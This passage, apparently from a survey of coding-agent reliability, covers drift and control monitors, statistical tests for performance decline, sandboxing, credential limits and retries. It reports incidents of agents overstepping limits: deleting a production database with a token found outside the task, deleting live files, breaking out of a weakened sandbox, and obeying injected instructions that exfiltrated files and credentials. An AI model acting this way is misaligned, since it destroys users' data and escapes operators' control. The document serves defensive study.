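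Coding agents could have a similar problem when one model takes over another's session. The new model might write correct code but leave the earlier model's bad edits in place. This is speculative, since the experiments did not involve code. Most models also recovered much better in a second simulation, where they had to decide the order of patients in an emergency room. And some of the apparent drift came from unclear instructions, since GPT-5-mini did much better once the prompt made clear that the whole budget included stocks it already held.

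The drift measure works because the experimenters labelled every stock in advance. Code has no such labels, so a monitor must judge whether each edit serves the request. Shen, Gong and colleagues found that models are not very good at this without training. On seven question-answering benchmarks, an untrained supervisor model improved an agent's score by 1.84 points. Reinforcement learning raised that gain to 6.66 points, with fewer than one intervention per task. They did not test the supervisor on coding either.

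### Conflicts that an agent notices and ignores

Sometimes an agent writes down a problem and carries on anyway. *Strained Coherence* (Pandya, Zhang and Lyu, 2026) looks for runs in which an agent explicitly acknowledges a conflict and then takes an action that doesn't resolve it.

In one run, the agent had to recover a diagram of which variables influence which, given that nothing influences the variable U. Its algorithm returned two arrows pointing into U. The agent noted the contradiction, then reversed the arrows without investigating why the algorithm had produced them. The diagram now met the requirement, but the run failed.

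Pandya and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read 44 complete Terminal-Bench 2 runs by Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and flag this pattern. Of the 16 runs it flagged, 15 failed (94%), compared with 13 of the 28 it did not flag (46%). The gap is large, but the sample is small. The gap was smaller among 43 runs by Gemma4-31B, where 75% of flagged runs failed compared with 55% of unflagged ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. Thirteen of the Gemma runs contained no written reasoning, so the detector had nothing to read.

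Counting words such as "however", "but" and "wait" worked nearly as well. When each method flagged 16 of the Qwen runs, 15 of those flagged by the detector failed, compared with 14 of those flagged by word counting. Unlike word counting, the detector quotes the conflict and the action that ignored it, which gives a developer something specific to check. But no human annotators confirmed that the flagged passages fit the definition, so the detector may be picking up some other sign of a struggling agent.

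The warning also comes late. In failed runs that were flagged, the first flag appeared a median of 84% of the way through for Qwen and 83% for Gemma. A live monitor might do worse, because the detector in this study read each run in full before flagging anything.

### The role, goal and evidence monitor

*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents a monitor for runs in which each step looks legitimate but the run as a whole no longer matches what the user authorised. The monitor tracks whether the agent stays within its role, pursues the assigned goal, and bases its actions on evidence from the task or environment.

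Before the run, a language model turns the request into a short list of things that must be true for the task to be complete. At each step, the model fills in a form with fixed categories. One field, for instance, records whether the step expands the task's scope, with the options "none", "slight" and "clear". Fixed formulas then convert the form into three deviations between 0 and 1, r_t for role, g_t for goal and e_t for evidence, and combine them:

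u_t = 0.34 r_t + 0.33 g_t + 0.33 e_t + 0.25 φ_t

The term φ_t adds weight only when all three deviations exceed 0.40. The monitor also keeps a running total, s_t = 0.85 s_{t−1} + u_t, in which older deviations count for less.

Small deviations add up in the running total. A score of u_t = 0.15 is well below the single-step alarm threshold of 0.75, but if it recurs at every step, the total passes its own threshold of 0.65 at the seventh step.

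He and colleagues tested the monitor on 248 runs they constructed, involving desktop tasks, financial documents and a clinical database. Of these, 80 completed the task properly, 81 departed from it at a known step, and 87 were "pseudo-consistent" runs that seemed to make progress but left requirements unmet, relied on weak evidence or continued after the work was done. On the runs with a planted departure, the two larger models used to fill in the form achieved an F1 above 93% in every domain. These models left at least 95.8% of the proper runs unflagged.

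The pseudo-consistent runs were much harder to detect. Median F1 across the nine combinations of model and domain was 18.2%, and scores ranged from 0% to 98.4%. The best result came from desktop tasks, where a changed setting or a saved file shows the work is complete. In the other two domains the agent mostly reads and reasons, so careful and empty checking look much the same.

### Why the two monitors score so differently

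An F1 above 93% seems hard to reconcile with the partial-run monitor's results, which would give an F1 of roughly 43%, but the tests differ in almost every respect.

| | Role, goal and evidence monitor | Partial-run monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the failures | Departures that the experimenters planted | Agents' own mistakes |
| Information about the task | Full task and a list of completion requirements | Task name, with or without core requirements |
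| Question | Has the run left the authorised task? | Has the run passed lock-in? |
| Successful detection | An alarm at any step of the run | A correct judgement on that partial run |

The planted departures are probably the biggest advantage. To create one, He and colleagues copied a proper run up to a chosen step and then gave the agent a new directive, such as pursuing a hidden side task, so that from then on it was doing something other than what the user had asked. The runs were short, averaging 7.9 steps, and the proper ones contained no unnecessary actions. Most real successful runs include errors that the agent later corrects.

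The agents in Zhao and colleagues' data were usually still trying to do the assigned task. An agent that builds the right website in the wrong folder hasn't taken on a new role or goal, and its actions make sense given what it believes. The monitor mostly scored poorly on the pseudo-consistent runs, which resemble this kind of failure more closely than the planted departures do.

The rise in the partial-run monitor's recall suggests that information about the task matters too. But even a monitor with the full request may not be able to tell whether the agent has met it. The 93% figure is good evidence that a monitor can recognise an agent that has started doing a different job, but weak evidence that it can recognise one that is doing the right job badly.

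### Loops, skipped steps and false premises

In-run detection works best on loops (oscillation) and skipped phases. Liu and colleagues examined 244 cases in which LivePlan turned a failure into a success. Oscillation disappeared from 104 of the 128 affected runs, and skipped phases disappeared from 37 of 72. In all 244 cases, the first intervention came within the first third of the run.

Even a correct alarm helps only if the agent acts on it. In one MiniMax-M2.5 run, the advisor correctly named all five parts of the fix. The agent made some of the changes, later decided that one was wrong, and undid it. It submitted an incomplete patch, though it had solved the same task without the monitor.

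An agent that works steadily from a false premise is much harder to catch because it may break no rule. When Wang and colleagues ran LivePlan on SWE-bench Lite for the Cadence study, 152 of the 300 tasks failed, and LivePlan never raised an alarm in 35 of those. In these runs, the agent had changed the wrong code, used faulty logic in the right place or fixed only part of the problem.

An alarm can also come too late and for the wrong reason. In the run where GPT-5 built a website outside its repository, a limit of seven steps per phase would probably have triggered an alarm while the agent was writing pages. By then the run had passed lock-in, and the alarm would have flagged the amount of editing rather than the wrong folder.

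The rule against skipping validation has a similar weakness. It checks only that the agent validated its patch in some way, so an agent can satisfy it by running a test suite that misses the bug.

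## Detecting change in an agent's performance over time

An agent can perform worse in April than it did in March on the same kind of work. A developer can detect such a decline only by comparing many runs from each period.

### Why an agent gets worse when its user has changed nothing

A coding agent depends on several things its user doesn't control. The provider may replace the model with a new version, or keep the model and change the software and hardware that run it. The harness may update itself, which can bring new default settings or standing instructions. Providers don't always announce such changes, as *AI Assurance* (2026) points out. Tools that monitor only errors and response times won't reveal them either, because an agent that writes slightly worse code still answers promptly and without an error.

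The software around the agent changes too. In April 2026, a minor update to MLX, a library for running models on Apple's chips, broke three of the programs in the *SiliconBench* (2026) benchmark. One stopped with an error, one no longer compiled, and one ran but produced no text. The developer's repository also changes, so fixing a bug in June may be harder than it was in January. The agent's success rate then falls even though the agent is as good as before.

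### Running the same tasks on a schedule

To tell whether an agent has got worse or its work has got harder, a team can run the agent on a fixed set of tasks every day or week. Each task includes a saved copy of the repository and exact versions of its dependencies. For every run, the team records whether the tests passed, what the run cost, how long it took and which tools the agent used, along with the versions of the model, harness and instructions. The tasks should be private, because a new model version that has memorised published fixes might score higher without being better at new tasks.

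*Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes a tracker of this kind, though it uses public tasks. The tracker runs Claude Code on 50 SWE-bench Pro tasks each day and combines the results by week and month. It uses the ordinary command-line program rather than a custom harness, so changes to either the model or Anthropic's harness can affect the score.

Even a fixed set of tasks needs maintenance. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports an audit that found problems in roughly 30% of Terminal-Bench 2.0, and repairing them raised accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. A team that repairs its tasks therefore has to rerun the old version of the agent on the repaired tasks before comparing it with the new one. Time limits also affect scores. With GPT-5.4, a longer limit closed a 20-point gap between two harnesses. A temporary slowdown on the provider's servers could presumably lower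 a score by pushing runs past the limit.

When a score falls, a team can look for the cause by changing one component at a time. OpenAI's Codex team did this in October 2025, after weeks of complaints that Codex had become worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team reran its evaluations across harness versions, two months of prompt changes and every type of hardware. The harness versions and prompts did not explain the complaints. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and the team removed it.

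The team found no single large fault, but it did find that Codex became less accurate each time it compacted a conversation, and that a growing share of sessions used compaction. Part of the decline may therefore have come from how people used Codex, which a benchmark of short tasks would not have revealed.

### How many runs it takes to detect a fall

Suppose an agent's true success rate falls from 60% to 50%. A team wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall (the test's power) and accepts a 5% chance of an alarm when nothing has changed (its significance level). If every run is independent, the number of runs needed in each period is approximately

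n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and the 80% power. The first bracket squared is about 7.85, the second is 0.24 + 0.25 = 0.49, and the squared difference is 0.01. The result is about 385 runs before the change and 385 after it.

| Fall in success rate | Runs needed in each period |
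|---|---|
| 60% to 40% | 95 |
| 60% to 50% | 385 |
| 60% to 55% | 1,531 |
| 60% to 57% | 4,231 |

Comparing one day's 50 runs with another day's 50 would detect the ten-point fall only about 17% of the time. Comparing one day's runs with a long, stable record would raise the chance to around 30%, and comparing one full week of 350 runs with another would raise it to about 76%. A tracker of this size can therefore detect a large decline, but probably not on the day it begins.

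A team that tests every day at the 5% significance level will get a false alarm about once every 20 days, even if the agent never changes.

The formula treats the two periods as unrelated samples, but a fixed task set allows a better comparison. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends comparing results task by task, which removes much of the noise from differences in task difficulty. McNemar's test does this by counting only the tasks whose result changed. If m tasks changed, all from pass to fail, the probability of a split at least that lopsided by chance is 2 × (1/2)^m. Five such tasks give 6%, just above the usual 5% threshold, and six give 3%.

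Six tasks out of 48 is 12.5 percentage points, so this test cannot detect a smaller fall on a 48-task set. Some tasks will also go from fail to pass by luck. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) accounts for this and estimates that a 48-task version of SWE-bench needs a true gap of 20.7 points for 80% power. That estimate comes from comparing different agents. Two versions of the same agent may agree on more tasks, which would make a smaller gap detectable.

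Repeating the whole set helps more. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that detecting a two-point difference between agents takes about 9 full benchmark runs per agent, and a one-point difference takes 36. Running 50 tasks seven times gives a more precise score on those tasks but little information about any other kind of work, so it is not equivalent to running 350 different tasks.

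### Comparing costs and tool calls

Cost and tool use vary from run to run, so they need a different comparison from success, which is a yes-or-no result. Three common measures compare a quantity's distribution in a baseline period with its distribution in a recent one.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test suits numerical quantities such as the cost of a run. For every possible cost, it compares the share of runs in one period that cost that much or less with the same share in the other period. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. If 70% of March's runs cost at most $1 but only 45% of April's did, the statistic is at least 0.25.

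The population stability index (PSI) is computed by sorting the data into categories. If a category's share was q in the baseline and is p now, it contributes (p − q) × ln(p/q), and the index is the sum over all categories. Kullback-Leibler divergence also compares shares, but each category contributes p × ln(p/q). It measures how poorly the baseline shares describe the recent data, and its value can change if the two periods are swapped. PSI is the sum of the divergences in both directions.

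Suppose 50% of an agent's tool calls used to read files, 30% edited them and 20% ran tests. Now 30% read files, 50% edit them and 20% run tests. The KL divergence of the new shares from the old is 0.3 × ln(0.6) + 0.5 × ln(1.67) + 0, or about 0.10, and the population stability index (PSI) is about 0.20. Credit-risk analysts often treat a PSI below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a large change, but those thresholds have no special meaning for coding agents. Neither measure shows whether a change is for the better. An agent might read fewer files because it has become better at finding the right ones.

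These measures can detect changes only in the quantity being compared. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) gives the example of an agent that approves 73% of credit applications before and after a change, but for different reasons. A test on its decisions would find no difference. Similarly, a coding agent could keep passing 60% of its tasks after it stops reading the code first and starts guessing at edits and repairing them. That habit might do little harm in a small benchmark project but much more in a large codebase.

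Logs from real work offer some evidence of such a shift. Stella Laurenzo, AMD's AI director, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. According to InfoQ (2026), she found that the agent had moved from researching first toward editing first. Her team also had a check that fired when the agent gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission. TechRadar reports that the check went from never firing in early March 2026 to firing about ten times a day. The agent wasn't given a fixed set of tasks, so some of the change could reflect different assignments.

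Narayanan and Nagaraj propose also monitoring the agent's written reasoning. Their method converts each run's reasoning into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how far the average of recent vectors has moved from an approved baseline. They tested it only in a simulation with artificial vectors, where it flagged all seven agents with large planted changes and none of the ten unchanged ones.

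The simulation also shows how easily a bad threshold can produce false alarms. The most critical agents had 500 baseline runs and 100 recent ones. When Narayanan and Nagaraj set the threshold by splitting the baseline into equal halves, it flagged unchanged agents about 90% of the time, because an average of 100 runs is noisier than an average of 250. Setting it with samples of 500 and 100 drawn from the baseline solved the problem.

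Other figures on agent drift also come from simulations. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose using Kullback-Leibler divergence to monitor outcomes and tool calls, but leave testing it for later work. They cite a study by Rath in which task success fell by 42%, with drift typically beginning after 73 interactions. Rath simulated all 847 workflows, so these figures do not show how quickly deployed coding agents decline.

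### Two documented declines at Anthropic

Anthropic has published detailed accounts of two periods in which its models or coding agent got worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers faults in the systems that run the company's models. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers three changes to the harness in spring 2026, when the underlying model service was unaffected.

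| What changed | Began | First fix or reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer prompts | August 5, 2025 | September 4 |
| A configuration error produced stray characters and syntax errors | August 25, 2025 | September 2 |
| A compiler bug sometimes discarded the most probable next word | August 25–26, 2025 | September 4 |
| Claude Code's default reasoning effort went from high to medium | March 4, 2026 | April 7 |
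| Claude Code kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | March 26, 2026 | April 10 |
| A new instruction limited the length of the model's messages | April 16, 2026 | April 20 |

Users noticed the 2025 decline first and began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback and opened an investigation only late in the month. The routing fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. A routine change on August 29 sent more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the Claude Code users active during the fault had at least one misrouted message. Some had many, because the system tended to send a user's later messages to the same server.

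Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because they were noisy and partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The small share of affected requests would have made detection very hard in any case. If 0.8% of an agent's runs were affected and all of them failed, a success rate of 60% would drop to about 59.5%, and detecting that drop would take more than 160,000 runs per period. Even if 16% of runs were affected, as in the worst hour, detection would take over 400 runs within that hour. Sorting results by server or hardware type makes such a fault easier to find, because the success rate on the faulty servers falls much further than the average. Anthropic planned to run evaluations continuously on its production systems.

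The 2026 decline was harder to trace because the three changes affected different users at different times. The first change, to medium effort, was a deliberate trade-off. Anthropic had found in tests that medium effort was slightly less capable but much faster, and it reversed the change after users said they preferred the better results.

The second was a bug in a feature meant to save money. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, but it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn. The agent therefore continued working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and strange tool choices. Code reviews, automated tests and internal use had all missed the bug. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and engineers needed more than a week to find its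 cause. An ordinary scheduled benchmark would probably have missed it too, since each task normally starts in a new session and runs without an hour's pause.

The length limit passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic then ran a broader set of evaluations, removing instructions line by line, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. If that means three percentage points from a starting rate of 60%, an unpaired comparison would need about 4,200 runs of each version to detect it reliably. The company plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions and to have more of its staff use the public version.

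### A general decline, a single error and a fault from the start

Scheduled runs work best for detecting a decline that affects many tasks and lasts long enough for results to accumulate. They can't identify a particular wrong patch. If an agent fails 40% of its tasks in two successive periods, comparing them correctly shows no change.

Drift detection also misses faults that were already present when the team recorded its baseline. If Claude Code had deleted the model's reasoning after every idle hour since its first release, the team would have had no better period to compare with. Similarly, if weak tests accept the same wrong patches in March and April, those patches count as successes in both months.

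## Sandboxing and limits on access

A sandbox limits in advance what an agent's commands can reach, so unlike a drift monitor, it doesn't have to detect a problem before it can help. If those commands can write only to one project's directory, an attempt to delete files anywhere else fails, whether the agent has misunderstood its task, followed a stranger's instructions or done what its user asked.

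Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) groups the risks by source. A user may direct the agent to do harm, on purpose or by running a destructive command without understanding it. The model may do something harmful that nobody requested. An outsider may also attack the agent, often through prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in a file, web page or tool result that the agent will read.

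Better models make fewer obvious mistakes, but Anthropic finds that they are also better at getting around restrictions, so the risk of misbehaviour doesn't necessarily fall. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes tests in which Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios.

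Developers can protect a coding agent by training the model, screening the outside content it reads, or restricting the environment it runs in. Training and screening make harmful actions less likely, but they sometimes fail. On one benchmark, prompt injection worked against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5–6% of cases when attackers could adapt over 100 attempts. Restrictions on the environment work regardless of what the model does, as long as they have no gaps.

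Five kinds of limit are common, and many setups combine several of them.

| Limit | What it restricts | What enforces it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system rules | A command and everything it starts | The computer's own kernel | Some tools stop working |
| Container | Every process inside it | The kernel, sometimes with an extra layer | Setup and start-up time |
| Virtual machine | A complete guest operating system | A hypervisor | Slower start, harder monitoring |
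| Network allowlist | Which domains a program can contact | A proxy or firewall | Interruptions when a task needs a new domain |
| Credentials kept outside | Which accounts the agent can use, and for what | A proxy or the service that issued the credential | Extra setup for each service |

### Operating-system rules on files and processes

An ordinary program must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or start another program. The kernel carries out or refuses each request. A process sandbox attaches extra rules to a command before it starts, and the kernel checks each later request against them. Any program the command starts inherits the same rules.

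Claude Code sandboxes commands with Seatbelt, a framework built into macOS, and bubblewrap, a Linux tool. By default, a sandboxed command can write to the working directory and a temporary directory, and can read much more widely. *Inside the Codex Sandbox* (2026) describes a similar design for OpenAI's agent, with a read-only mode, a mode that permits writes to the workspace but blocks the network by default, and a mode with no restrictions.

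These rules add little delay, but they protect only the people who use them. Codex's sandbox is on by default, but Claude Code's is off until the user enables it. On native Windows, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox.

The Claude Code sandbox also covers only shell commands. According to Anthropic's documentation, the built-in tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules, so a sandbox rule against reading a file doesn't stop the agent's Read tool from opening it. Hooks (scripts that run automatically at set points) and local MCP servers (add-on programs that give an agent more tools) keep the user's full access. Bolin describes a similar gap in Codex.

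Two fallbacks weaken the boundary further. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude Code may retry it outside. Depending on the settings, a person or a classifier has to approve the retry, or it runs without approval. If a missing dependency keeps the sandbox from starting, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed by default. A developer who needs a firm boundary has to turn off both fallbacks.

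Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes how to close the gap around tools and hooks by starting the whole Claude Code process under the same operating-system rules. The developer then has to list every directory and domain the program itself needs, including its own configuration files and the address of the model service.

### Containers and virtual machines

A container gives a group of processes their own file system and network settings. Programs inside it can access only the parts of the host computer that someone has mounted (made available). The entire harness can run inside the container, so the boundary also covers its file tools and hooks. An ordinary container still shares the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw may let a program escape.

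Anthropic's chat service, claude.ai, runs code in containers protected by gVisor, which handles many of a program's system requests itself instead of passing them to the host's kernel. Each session gets a temporary file system on Anthropic's servers. The agent can do very little damage there, but it also can't reach the user's files or keep a workspace between sessions.

A virtual machine gives the agent a simulated computer with its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor separates it from the host. Small versions such as Firecracker leave out most of the simulated hardware to start faster. Virtual machines offer the strongest separation of these options, but Anthropic rates the setup effort as high. Many can also save snapshots, which are useful for rollback.

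Anthropic chose a virtual machine for Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for general office work, because it didn't expect the agent's users to judge shell commands. The only parts of the host that the machine can access are a folder the user selects and a configuration folder. Cowork can mount a folder as read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete.

The design had practical drawbacks. In the first version, the agent loop ran inside the virtual machine, so a failed start made the whole product unusable. Anthropic moved the loop outside and kept code execution inside, so the agent can still respond and help when the virtual machine breaks. Corporate security software also could no longer monitor activity inside the virtual machine, which appears from the host as a single opaque process. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, but these don't replace live monitoring.

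### Network allowlists

File limits and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic explains that an agent with an open network connection can send private keys to a stranger, while an agent with free access to files can escape the sandbox and gain network access.

In Claude Code, sandboxed commands can't connect to the internet directly. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, their traffic goes through a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy checks each destination against a list of approved domains, and the user normally has to approve any new one. An agent that needs to download a package from an unfamiliar site therefore has to wait for approval.

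An allowlist controls which domains an agent can send data to, but it may not control what happens there. Cowork's allowlist had to include api.anthropic.com because the product can't work without Anthropic's service. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could exploit this with hidden instructions and the attacker's own key for the service. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because the domain was approved.

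Anthropic now thinks of each entry on an allowlist as a "capability grant", because approving a domain approves every function a program can reach through it. It fixed this case by adding a second proxy, which accepts only requests that carry the session's own token.

### Credentials outside the boundary

Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to an account. An agent that can read a credential can do anything it permits, so it is safest to keep credentials out of the agent's environment. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, a proxy outside the virtual machine holds the user's GitHub token and issues a narrower credential for the repository. Cowork leaves the user's credentials in the host's keychain and gives the virtual machine a limited session token, which an administrator can revoke separately.

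In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions. One step was to read a file of Amazon cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs.

Defences in the model had little basis for detecting the theft, because they depend on inferring what the user wants, and the user had supplied the instructions. Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have stopped it, by hiding the file or blocking the connection. Claude Code's default sandbox would not have hidden the file, because it permits reads outside the project. Its network rules could have blocked the upload, provided nobody approved the new domain.

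### Why frequent approval prompts lose their value

Claude Code launched with a simpler defence, in which the agent could read files freely but had to ask permission before writing a file, running a shell command or using the network. Users approved about 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic reports that people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them.

The approval rate alone doesn't prove that people stopped reading, because most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless. But this means that a dangerous command usually comes after a long run of safe ones, and the user has to spot it in a line of shell code. An approved command may also trigger further actions. The software blog Arrange Act Assert points out that a person approving an installation step looks only at that step, while a sandbox limits everything that follows from it.

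Adding an operating-system sandbox to Claude Code cut the number of permission prompts by 84%, because the agent could run most commands inside the sandbox without asking. This figure doesn't show whether accidents became less common. But 16 prompts are easier to read than 100, and they are more likely to concern something that needs a decision.

Another way to reduce prompts is to have a classifier review the agent's actions. Claude Code's auto mode does this and blocks only about 0.4% of harmless commands, but it misses about 17% of overeager actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user asked for. If the misses were independent, the chance that at least one of five such actions got through would be 1 − 0.83⁵, or about 61%. Anthropic recommends auto mode as an extra layer inside a sandbox and warns against using it to replace the sandbox.

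Experienced users auto-approve actions about twice as often as new users but also interrupt the agent more often, which seems to be their own compromise. This can work well for someone who is watching closely, but they have to notice the problem in time.

Prompts also can't stop code that runs before they appear. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of code that ran before Claude Code asked whether the user trusted a folder. In the simplest case, an attacker put a hook in a repository's settings file, and Claude Code ran it on startup. Anthropic now delays loading such settings until the user answers.

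### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database that PocketOS's customers were using. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to April 24, 2026.

Jer Crane, the company's founder, published a detailed account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Crane wrote that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the company's cloud provider, Railway.

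The agent searched for a token that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete storage. The agent sent one request to Railway's API. Railway's system checked that the token was valid and deleted the volume at once, without asking for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the production data, along with the backups stored on the same volume.

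The most recent backup Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers were arriving to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This is weak evidence about what caused the deletion, since a model can produce a plausible explanation afterward without having reasoned that way. The reply also listed safety rules that the agent had broken, including one against running destructive commands the user hadn't requested. Those rules were text in its prompt, and nothing enforced them.

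On April 27, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, which early reports had described as permanently lost. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that the recovery was apparently complete. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and the recovered data presumably came from there. By then, the customers had gone through a weekend of emergency work.

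Crane writes that every Railway token has full powers. But Abdelwahab, who works at Railway, replies that the company already offered tokens limited to a workspace, a project or a single environment, though he concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

A token restricted to staging would have prevented the deletion. But Crane needed the token to manage domains, and if those domains belonged to the production system, a token restricted to production might still have been able to delete its storage. The safest token would have permitted only changes to domains.

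The missing safeguard was therefore a limit on what the token could do. A sandbox on the developer's computer could not have protected the volume directly, because the deletion happened on Railway's servers. It might have hidden the file containing the token or blocked the connection to Railway. But an agent working on a staging environment at Railway may well need that connection, and a list of approved domains can't allow staging and block production when both use the same address.

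Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the older interface that the agent called did not. The company has since added the same delay to that interface and now also delays the deletion of backups.

### 48,000 files deleted through Windows junctions

In September 2026, a developer said on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted much of his working data. He later removed the post, so the details rest on his account and the press coverage of it. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that he had asked for a series of repairs to software that analyses stock-options data. The agent was supposed to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the live files alone.

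Ten of the eleven jobs went smoothly. The last required the agent to replace an old test copy of the system with a fresh one. The old copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look ordinary but point to another location, in this case the live files.

The agent wrote a cleanup script in Python. According to Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, the script included a safeguard against following symbolic links, which are pointers similar to junctions. Windows treats junctions differently, so the safeguard missed them, and the script followed them and deleted whatever it found at their targets.

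The script removed 55,550 files in 103 seconds. Only 7,332 of them belonged to the test copy, and the other 48,218 were live. It also destroyed the stored contents and history in the local Git repository. Git could still list thousands of file names but could not restore the files, and the developer had no remote copy.

Here the developer had told the agent to leave the live files alone, but the operating system still allowed its script to delete them. If he was running Claude Code directly on Windows, its built-in sandbox wasn't available. A container or virtual machine could have protected the files if he had mounted them as read-only or given the agent only a copy.

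Anthropic warns that a sandbox must also work out where a link leads before checking whether that location is permitted. Otherwise, a link inside an approved folder can lead outside it, a flaw much like the one in the cleanup script.

Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports a similar accident. Claude Opus 4.8 was testing whether a cleanup script would refuse to delete dangerous targets, and the script refused to delete the user's home directory. But the test's own cleanup step reused the same variable name and deleted the directory. The developer recovered most of his data. When it is on, Claude Code's sandbox confines writes to the project and temporary directories, a limit that would probably have prevented the loss.

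### Wrong work inside the boundary

A sandbox works well against damage outside its boundary because it doesn't depend on what the agent believes. The agent in the junction incident may have been certain that it was deleting a test copy, but a read-only live directory would have stopped it anyway. A blocked action also produces an error message, so the agent and the harness can detect a mistake that might otherwise go unnoticed. The agent may still misread the message, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did when it mistook a missing program for a missing permission.

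A sandbox does not check whether the actions it permits are correct. GPT-5 built its website in the wrong folder, but it had permission to write there. Qwen3-32B broke a correct Django fix by editing a file that it needed to edit. The agent that cleared a directory to free disk space destroyed the only copy of an experiment. A sandbox would have prevented this only if somebody had put that directory off limits beforehand.

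Tighter limits don't prevent mistakes that an agent makes with the access its task requires. To fix a bug, an agent must be able to change the code, so it can also change the code wrongly. Similarly, an agent that updates customer records can enter the wrong values. Removing the access would prevent these mistakes but make the task impossible. Limits that are too tight can also make checking harder, for example when the agent can't download a package that the tests require.

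Files written inside a sandbox may also take effect outside it later. Anthropic warns that a session that can edit Claude Code's configuration can leave a hook that runs without restrictions the next time the program starts. An ordinary bug escapes the sandbox more easily, because once a developer accepts and deploys a faulty patch, it runs with all the application's normal access.

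## Retries

Retries are meant to turn a failed attempt into a successful one. A sandbox can't do this, though it can stop an agent from doing harm outside its task. The word "retry" can refer to four procedures, which suit different failures.

| Kind of retry | How it works | What it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a call | The harness sends the same request again after a delay | Faults that clear by themselves, such as an overloaded server |
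| Repairing | The agent revises its work with the error message in view | Mistakes that the message helps to locate |
| Restarting | The agent begins the task again with an empty history | A bad run on a task the agent can usually solve |
| Selecting | The agent makes several attempts and the harness keeps one | Tasks the agent sometimes solves, if something can recognise the right attempt |

### Repeating a failed call

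Network errors and rate limits often disappear within seconds, so the harness can send the same request again without involving the model. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents built on small models, uses exponential backoff, doubling the wait after each failure up to 30 seconds. It adds some random variation to the wait so that many programs don't all retry an overloaded server at once. By default it stops after three retries, and it doesn't retry errors it classes as unrecoverable.

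Retrying a call can't fix a permanent error, such as a program that isn't installed, and models often handle these errors badly. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 400 tasks with simulated tools for jobs such as booking travel, and made a chosen tool fail either once or every time. Recovering from a permanent error meant switching to another tool or, if there was none, stopping. Even with a prompt that warned of failures and outlined ways to recover, the models recovered from 81% of the temporary errors but only 38% of the permanent ones.

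In other runs, the tool returned plausible but wrong data instead of an error. Recovery fell to about 28% when this happened once. Repeating the call would have produced the right data, but the models had no error message to prompt them to do so.

Retrying after a timeout is riskier, because the request may have gone through before the connection dropped. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that agents that retry after such failures without checking whether the action succeeded often repeat actions that had already gone through.

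### Repairing with the error message in view

When a test fails, the harness adds the failure message to the prompt and asks for another edit, because rerunning the test on the same code is usually pointless. How well this works depends on how much information the message contains.

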